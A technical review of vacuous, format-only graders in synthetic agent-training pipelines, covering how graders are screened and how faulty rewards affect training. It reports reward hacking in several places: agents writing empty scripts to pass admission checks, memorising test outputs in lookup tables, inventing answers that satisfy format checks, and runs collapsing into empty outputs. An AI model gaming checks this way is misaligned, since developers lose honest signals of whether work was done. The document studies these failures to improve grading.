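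An answer can have the right form, and be hard to produce, without completing the task. In the cybersecurity tasks in *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's report on its models, an agent must construct an input that triggers a particular bug in a program. A grader that accepted any crash would reject an empty submission and accept the reference input. But complex C and C++ programs can have dozens of reachable ways to crash, so an agent could pass by triggering a different bug. Xiaomi's grader therefore requires the type of fault and its location to match the original crash report. Because the crash report supplies both, the grader's author doesn't have to work out the right answer.

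A second K2 pipeline generates databases and tasks that an agent completes by calling tools. It requires that the reference solution runs and that the grader accepts the resulting database and rejects the initial one. It also checks rows that the task shouldn't touch. A similar check would catch the unwanted changes that Claude Opus 4.8's grader missed in the profile-update task.

### Wrong submissions that fail

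The K2 team also built a "task factory" that turns science questions from Stack Exchange and arXiv into tasks. Every grader must accept the reference solution and give a score of 0 to submissions that are empty, wrong, malformed, truncated or partly correct. The developers explain that a verifier that has seen only the reference answer "has not been tested".

Testing a grader with wrong answers doesn't reveal every fault. Some of the factory's graders tested a program on a fixed set of cases, and an agent could score 1 by storing the expected outputs in a table with 25 entries. Such a grader does check content and would reject an arbitrary wrong answer, so the developers added a test that replays memorised outputs. They also found graders that shared a mistake with the reference solution, such as the same wrong formula, so the reference solution passed and correct answers failed. To catch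 these, the factory uses separate code to derive the grader's answer and the reference solution's answer, and substitutes the expected answer back into the original problem.

The factory's published results put a rough upper limit on how many of its graders accept everything. An open model attempts each task four times, and its pass rate determines the task's difficulty label. A grader that passed every attempt should produce an "easy" label, and only 4% of the 9,220 tasks have one. This limit does not cover graders that accept only some wrong answers.

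A pipeline can also have the model write test examples alongside the grader. Yin and colleagues describe *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* as a system that generates tasks, verification functions and test examples together for reinforcement learning. These examples can expose a format-only grader if some are well-formed but wrong.

The most systematic screening is the one Yin and colleagues used to choose reliable graders for VerifierBench. It has six checks, and it tests the collection of submissions as well as the grader:

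1. **Replay:** run the grader on every submission and compare the verdict with the intended one.
2. **Repeatability:** run it again from the same starting state and confirm that the verdict doesn't change.
3. **Provenance:** link each verdict to the exact submission and version of the grader.
4. **Consistent labels:** confirm that submissions that look identical to the grader don't have opposite labels.
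5. **Trivial baselines:** try graders that accept everything, reject everything or accept only the reference solution, and confirm that the collection exposes each one.
6. **Mutation testing:** alter one check in the grader and confirm that at least one verdict changes.

A collection in which every wrong submission is a missing file could still expose all three trivial baselines without testing whether a grader rejects a file with the wrong contents. Mutation testing can find that gap. For example, removing the name comparison from a customer grader would change no verdict, which would show that the collection needs a file with the wrong names.

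Mutation testing can also reveal a condition that never fails, such as one ending in `or True`, because removing it changes nothing. The researchers altered graders in 1,410 ways, including replacing a condition with unconditional acceptance, and their collection of about 22 submissions per task detected every change. That many is practical for a benchmark, but a pipeline with tens of thousands of tasks would have to generate the submissions automatically, and some of the labels would be wrong.

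Xiaomi looks for wrong submissions among actual attempts at the tasks. A coding agent tries each task four times, and an auditing agent examines the four patches, the test results and the full logs. The auditor first works out what a correct solution requires, then judges each patch and compares its verdict with the grader's. A patch that passed but looks wrong suggests that the tests are too lenient, while one that failed but looks right suggests that they are too strict or that something broke.

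These attempts have an advantage over invented wrong answers because they contain mistakes that a real agent makes. But the comparison is useful only if at least one attempt is wrong. If the agent solves a task with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attempt in four is $1-p^4$, which is 99% when $p = 0.3$ but only 34% when $p = 0.9$. On an easy task, the auditor will often have only correct patches to compare, although it can still notice an empty test by reading it.

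For office tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* describes collecting attempts from models of different ability, which should supply more failures. The developers also create submissions that look correct without solving the task, and they check for unintended changes to other files and databases. A reviewing agent then tightens criteria that accept incomplete work and loosens criteria that reject valid work.

### How pipelines may produce empty checks

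The K2 developers observed one cause directly. The agent had to produce a script that passed the admission check, and it took a shortcut by writing an empty script, which was less work than writing a real one. The developers say this happened "often" in their initial runs but give no number.

Selection is another cause, and it doesn't require the model to take shortcuts. If some graders are vacuous to begin with and the reference check discards sound ones for being too strict, the vacuous share rises. Nobody has measured the size of this effect in a production pipeline. A developer could do so by reading random samples of graders from before and after the check.

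A third explanation is that the model writing the grader doesn't know the answer. A model that can't work out the three biggest customers can still write code that requires three strings. This is plausible but unproven, and the results from VerifierBench count somewhat against it, because models there had no reference solution and mostly wrote graders that were too strict. Not knowing the answer may therefore lead to both graders that are too strict and graders that check only form, with the reference check removing only the strict ones.

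Some developers try to prevent the problem by making sure there is an answer to compare with. The K2 task factory rejects questions whose answers are proofs, opinions or prose, and has the agent calculate the answer with a script before writing any assertion. Xiaomi's office tasks do include open-ended work. Code checks database values and file formats, while a language model assesses content that code can't easily compare. This division is sensible, but a developer who later removed the language model to save money could be left with little more than format checks.

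The last explanation is that repair loosens the grader. When a reference solution fails its tests, a model can correct the solution, correct the tests or delete the assertion that failed. A pipeline that checks only whether the reference solution passes will accept all three. Deleted assertions could therefore cancel the benefit of repairing sound graders. In the earlier example, 360 graders failed the reference check. If repair fixed 300 of them and made the other 60 vacuous, all 1,000 graders would be admitted and 160 would be vacuous. That is 16%, about the same share as if the developer had discarded all 360.

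This remains a conjecture because the developers' accounts of their repair loops include no direct evidence, such as successive versions of a grader in which assertions disappear. The nearest measurement comes from Yin and colleagues, who compared GPT-6 Astra's graders at low and high reasoning effort. For function-call tasks in one harness, the high-effort graders accepted 63 more correct submissions, but they also made 128 new false acceptances and corrected only three earlier ones. Extra work can therefore make graders more lenient towards both right and wrong answers, although this comparison involved no repair against a reference solution.

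Whether repair can loosen a grader also depends on what the pipeline allows the model to change. In the published algorithm for *ML-AutoResearch*, the debugging loop regenerates the starter code and leaves the evaluation script alone. When a grader rejects a correct answer, the K2 task factory requires the agent to fix the instruction first, then the handling of formats, and never to lower the scientific standard. Wu and colleagues also allow repair, but their acceptance rule wouldn't detect a repair that deleted the assertions.

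### What stricter checks discard

Developers may object that stricter checks throw away sound tasks. They already discard a great many:

| Pipeline | Before filtering | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SCALECUA* | over 24,000 candidate tasks | nearly 3,000 | about 12% |
| Cai and colleagues | 914 candidate tasks | 555 | 61% |
| Wu and colleagues | 291 generation attempts | 100 | 34% |
| *K2-Horizon*, pull requests | about 64,000 validated environments | 38,000 | 59% |
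| *K2-Horizon*, task factory | not stated | 9,220 | unknown |

The percentages aren't comparable, because each pipeline's count starts at a different point. Several of the 291 attempts may concern the same task, and the 64,000 environments had already cleared fail-to-pass. The table also doesn't show how many graders each pipeline excluded for accepting too much. Cai and colleagues attribute their 359 rejections to environments or configurations that still didn't work after debugging. The K2 developers rated their environments on grader integrity, missing software and other criteria, but don't give a total for each. The task factory logs every attempt, so its developers could probably publish that number. Xiaomi's account of its audits gives no rejection counts.

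Discarded tasks are easy to replace if generating a task takes few tokens. Wu and colleagues used 2.88 million tokens to obtain 100 tasks, or about 28,800 each. If a stricter check wrongly discarded 10% of those tasks, the average would rise to about 32,000 tokens per remaining task. Running a grader on an untouched environment or a prepared wrong answer requires no further model output.

Auditing real attempts takes many more tokens. Attempts in Xiaomi's training runs averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. If its audit attempts are as long, four of them use 440,000 to 600,000 tokens per task, 15 to 21 times as many as Wu and colleagues used to create a task. A developer on a small budget could use prepared wrong answers for every task and audit real attempts for only a sample of tasks.

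Testing graders with wrong answers can be worthwhile even if it loses some sound tasks. After the reference check in the earlier example, 100 vacuous graders and 540 sound ones remained. Suppose 40 of the 100 also pass an unsolved environment. Excluding them leaves 60 vacuous graders out of 600, which brings the vacuous share back to the original 10%. If wrong answers then expose 54 of those 60 but also lead the developer to discard a tenth of the sound graders by mistake, 6 of the remaining 492 graders are vacuous, or 1.2%.

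The objection is stronger when a check removes a particular kind of task. If the grader looks only at the database, requiring the unsolved environment to fail excludes every task in which the right outcome is to change nothing, such as refusing a forbidden refund. A model trained on the remaining tasks would get no practice at refusing. Requiring partly correct answers to score 0 excludes graders that give partial credit, and rejecting questions with prose answers excludes essays.

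Developers can keep many of these tasks by changing the check. For the refund task, they would grade the agent's reply as well as the database. For a grader that gives partial credit, they could require a partly correct answer to score less than the reference solution and an empty answer to score 0.

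## Training experiments with rewards that test only format

A vacuous grader that passes the admission checks supplies rewards or selects transcripts for training a model. What the model learns depends on the training method and on what the model already tends to do.

### Eight attempts at one task

GRPO, the training algorithm introduced with the customer task, gives each attempt a weight, usually called its *advantage*. Suppose that of a model's eight attempts at a task, two are malformed, four are well-formed but wrong, and two are correct. Under a format-only reward, the two malformed attempts score 0 and the other six score 1. The mean score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 0.43$.

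| Attempts | Format-only reward | Advantage | Reward for correct content | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 malformed | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 well-formed but wrong | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 correct | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.73 |

The format-only reward reinforces well-formed wrong answers as strongly as well-formed right ones. This effect fades as the model learns the format. If a share $q$ of attempts is well-formed, each well-formed attempt gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, which falls to zero when $q$ reaches 1. Learning from the task declines gradually, because even when only 1% of attempts are malformed, about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one and so still provide a training signal.

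A grader that accepts everything gives every answer in a group the same reward, so it only wastes computing time. Some training systems discard such groups automatically. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that these groups are common even when the grader is correct. A developer therefore can't treat them as a sign of a vacuous grader.

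Training can shift the balance between right and wrong answers even when both receive the same advantage. Suppose a model has one adjustable number for each of the three kinds of attempt, and a higher number makes that kind more likely. The expected update to each number is the probability of that kind times its advantage, which is −0.43 for malformed attempts, +0.29 for wrong answers and +0.14 for correct ones. Wrong answers become more likely relative to correct ones because they were more common to begin with. Real models are far more complicated, but the example shows how training without a content check can strengthen existing tendencies.

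Penalising effort or length makes a grader that checks only form more harmful. Suppose a model makes eight well-formed attempts at a problem. Six are wrong guesses of 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and two are correct answers of 5,000 tokens. If the developer deducts 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, the guesses score 0.99 and the correct answers 0.95. The guesses get an advantage of +0.58 and the correct answers −1.73, so the model learns to guess instead of working out the answer. A penalty ten times smaller would give almost the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. In Dr. GRPO, a variant without that division, a small penalty would have a small effect. If the grader checked content, the correct answers would score 0.95 and the guesses −0.01, so the correct answers would get the positive advantage.

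### Failed transcripts in a filtered training set

Developers can also fine-tune a model on only the transcripts that pass, as Chae and colleagues did with their copied websites. This method doesn't subtract the average reward, so a vacuous task still contributes to training even when every attempt passes.

Suppose a training set has 100 vacuous tasks and 900 tasks with perfect graders. Each task gets eight attempts, and 30% of the attempts in each group are correct. If all attempts at the vacuous tasks are well-formed, the filter keeps all 800 of those transcripts, including 560 failures. It keeps only the 2,160 correct transcripts from the other tasks. Failures then make up 19% of the kept transcripts, although only 10% of the tasks are vacuous. Vacuous tasks are overrepresented because their graders keep every attempt, while the perfect graders discard 70%.

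Keeping at most one passing transcript per task reduces the problem. If attempts are independent, about 848 of the 900 sound tasks have at least one success. Adding one transcript from each of the 100 vacuous tasks gives about 948 transcripts, of which around 70 (7%) are failures.

The harm also depends on which model produced the transcripts. Training a model on all eight of its own attempts mostly reinforces what it already does, but if the transcripts come from another model, the student also learns that model's mistakes.

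A few bad transcripts can sometimes harm training. Gupta and Joshi report that Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on transcripts, 1.2% of which contained *reward hacking*, or exploiting a flaw in the grader to earn reward without doing the task. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six models began hacking within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Keeping only transcripts in which the task was truly done removed the inherited hacking. But the hacking transcripts showed the models a way to cheat, whereas most of the 560 failures would be ordinary mistakes.

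### Rewarding any answer in a box

The best-known experiment with a format-only reward uses mathematics questions rather than agent tasks. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained models with GRPO and gave a reward of 1 to any response with at least one non-empty `\boxed{}`, the command that marks a final answer. A boxed 7 earned the same reward whether the correct answer was 7 or 12. They also trained the models on the same questions with other rewards. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Its accuracy then rose by:

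| A response earned a reward of 1 for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| giving the correct answer | 29.1 |
| matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| nothing, since a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| having something in the box | 13.8 |

The format reward also helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from spurious rewards or got worse, and OLMo2-7B-SFT lost accuracy under the format reward.

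Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement came from writing Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, even though it couldn't run any. It solved 60.9% of the problems it approached with code and 28.0% of the others. After 150 steps with the format reward, it used code on 466 problems, up from 325, and solved 357, up from 247. It had switched from prose to code on 152 problems, which accounted for 83 of the 110 extra correct answers. The gain was then 22 points, but some of it had apparently disappeared by the end of training, when the 13.8-point gain was measured.

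Shao and colleagues then manipulated the use of code directly. Making the model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any training, slightly more than the format reward did. When they rewarded boxed answers only if the response didn't mention Python, the format reward stopped helping, but rewarding correct answers under the same condition still helped. OLMo2-7B-SFT, which often writes code but is less accurate when it does, gained 8.9 points from the format reward under this condition. A constant reward changed nothing, as expected from the advantage formula.

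These controls give convincing evidence that code is part of the explanation, but they don't separate its effect from others. The format reward may also teach a model to put its answer where the benchmark can extract it. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that answer extraction alone can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points. Banning Python could cancel the gain from better answer placement by taking away the model's better method.

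### Disputed explanations for the gains

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have seen the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi describe a contamination study in which the model reconstructed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards, including format-only ones, lead Qwen2.5 models to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

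Some of Shao and colleagues' own results fit the explanation that the models had memorised answers. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, the format reward raised accuracy by 10.3 points and the reward for correct answers raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, whose questions postdate the models' training data, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the researchers put different numbers into familiar problems, which memorised answers can't explain.

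The gains from random rewards are also puzzling because the average advantage of these rewards is zero. In their revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute these gains to *clipping*, GRPO's limit on how far an update can change a token's probability. They argue that the limit favours whatever the model already tends to write. When they removed clipping, random rewards no longer improved performance reliably, although individual runs could still get better or worse by chance.

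*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it argues that the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal and that models outside the Qwen family can also gain. The paper also states that its training questions don't overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's training sources, but the model may still have seen the test questions. The clipping dispute matters less for format rewards, because they produce an advantage without the clipping bias as long as some responses lack a box.

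*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) connects the gains to the prompt as well as the starting model. One experiment trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless tokens, once with an instruction to solve a maths problem and once without. Training had different effects with and without the instruction, even though the reward was unrelated to correctness in both cases.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, by comparing them with official or standardised evaluations. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the score that better prompting achieves without training. This is a reasonable demand, because Shao and colleagues found that even irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could substantially raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score.

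None of these explanations requires the reward to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The box check treats all boxed answers alike, and its 13.8-point gain was smaller than the gain from rewards assigned by coin toss, so a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that a grader is good. The same caution applies to agents. If accuracy rises after training on model-written graders, the developer needs to know whether a random reward would have raised it too, and whether the gain appears in another model family.

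### A format reward beside an outcome reward

Format rewards have a more useful role in agent training. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline called Agent World Model, in which GPT-5 writes 1,000 environments, each with a database and tools, and 10,000 tasks with verification code. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 3,315 of the tasks. If an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist or supplies malformed arguments, the attempt ends immediately with a reward of −1. Otherwise the agent gets 1 for completing the task, 0.1 for completing part of it and 0 for failing.

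In the example of eight attempts, the two malformed ones would now score −1, the four wrong ones 0 and the two correct ones 1. The mean is zero, so the advantages are −1.41, 0 and +1.41. Wrong attempts get no reinforcement, and if every attempt becomes well-formed, the correct ones still score higher than the wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues found that without the format reward, the format error rate stayed above 20% after 50 training steps and the task completion rate levelled off below 40%. With the reward, format errors quickly fell to a low level and attempts took about 27% less time on average.

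The format reward may also have taught an unwanted habit. One format rule requires a multi-turn agent to make at least one successful tool call beyond listing the tools. In a benchmark category that tests resistance to hallucination, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 76.4% to 70.8% after training. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because their format reward always encourages tool use and penalises refusals. This is plausible, but the 4-billion model's score hardly changed and the 14-billion model's rose slightly.

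The researchers also compared three ways of judging the outcome. A language model could read the transcript, code could check the database and the final answer, or a language model could read the transcript together with the output of the code. The resulting models scored as follows, in per cent:

| Model size | Benchmark | Before training | Language model only | Code only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
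| 4 billion | BFCLv3 | 54.9 | 51.9 | 55.7 | 64.5 |
| 4 billion | τ²-bench | 15.8 | 15.7 | 14.9 | 22.6 |
| 8 billion | BFCLv3 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| 8 billion | τ²-bench | 26.4 | 26.4 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| 14 billion | BFCLv3 | 61.3 | 65.4 | 65.0 | 70.2 |
| 14 billion | τ²-bench | 36.7 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 |

Combined grading did best in every row. Training with code-only grading lowered the largest model's τ²-bench score by 7 points. For that model, code-only grading did slightly worse on both benchmarks than grading with only a language model, although Wang and colleagues describe code-only grading as better.

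They attribute the weakness of code checks mainly to false rejections in imperfect environments. In one case, the agent tried to create a routine and the transcript showed success, but the database hadn't changed. Code that expected a change would have rejected the attempt. In another case, a tool-calling error misled the agent into creating a duplicate event and adding a session to it. Those steps succeeded, so a judge reading only the transcript could have missed the mistake, but code caught it because the event named in the task hadn't changed.

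The comparison doesn't show how many of the verification functions were vacuous. In the combined method, the language model could make up for a vacuous function by reading the transcript, which would hide the fault. The reliability test wouldn't expose leniency either, because it measured how often repeated verdicts on the same transcript agreed. GPT-5.1 scored 95.5%, but a judge that approved everything would score 100%.

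### The missing experiment and its closest substitutes

No published experiment appears to vary the share of vacuous graders in agent training and measure the effect. Gupta and Joshi searched the literature up to September 2026 and concluded that training studies of agentic verification "do not yet exist". That conclusion is slightly too strong, because Wang and colleagues trained agents under three kinds of grading, though they neither controlled nor measured the graders' error rates. Zhang and colleagues also trained agents in web environments they had repaired, but they fixed broken sites and impossible tasks rather than lenient graders.

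In the closest experiment, reported in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a public collection. The reward came from the original tests, about three per task, in one set of runs and from roughly 105 automatically generated tests per task in the other. Everything else was the same, and Zhang had registered the main analyses in advance.

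The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But the model trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the difference. Zhang examined all 2,821 passes that the larger suite would have rejected and found that about 48% rewarded programs that were actually wrong. The rate of these passes didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes, so the model didn't seem to be learning to exploit the tests.

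This result is reassuring about tests with gaps but less so about vacuous tests, because a program has to get some cases right to pass MBPP's original tests, which compare its output with expected values. Zhang also limits the conclusion to small models and 400 training steps.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that more lenient graders did more damage. They started with a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers and added deliberate errors. One version also accepted answers close to the right one. With that version, nearly every attempt earned the reward by about step 50, and progress stalled for the same reason that learning stops in the format-only calculation.

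In other versions, the checker accepted any response that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% under the correct checker. A model could open with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but with "python" it learned to write code-like text and invent the output.

In Shao and colleagues' experiments, rewarding Qwen2.5-Math for answers that contained the word "python" raised its accuracy, because the model was already more accurate when it used code. The harm from an irrelevant requirement therefore depends on what else the model does when it meets the requirement. A rule that a file must contain three names could be harmless if the agent has already calculated them, but damaging if the agent finds it easier to invent them.

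Graders that accept empty work may be the most dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs on mathematics with a language-model judge. Five collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, and the models learned this behavior within about 170 steps. An agent that can pass by doing nothing might learn to do so just as quickly, but this is still a prediction.

### Effects on other behaviour

Zhang cites a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that learning to hack rewards can generalise to broad misalignment, meaning unwanted behaviour well beyond the original tasks. Zhang also cites Beigi and colleagues, whose model's hacking rate fell to 3% under a correct reward, although the model kept the ability to hack. A model that rarely cheats after a developer repairs its graders may therefore still be able to cheat.

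These findings apply only partly to vacuous graders. Zhang suggests that the spread to other behaviour depends on the model's actions being a form of cheating, which writing honest but incorrect programs is not. The MBPP experiment didn't test for this spread. An agent that adds up the orders incorrectly and still gets a reward has likewise made an honest mistake. An agent that invents three names because the grader accepts anything is closer to reward hacking, and a penalty on effort would push it further toward that behaviour.

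Faulty rewards can also damage unrelated abilities without any sign of cheating. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training with uncorrected errors in a mathematics reward. That reward rejected some correct answers and passed some wrong ones. A vacuous grader makes only the second kind of error, so it might do less harm or a different kind.
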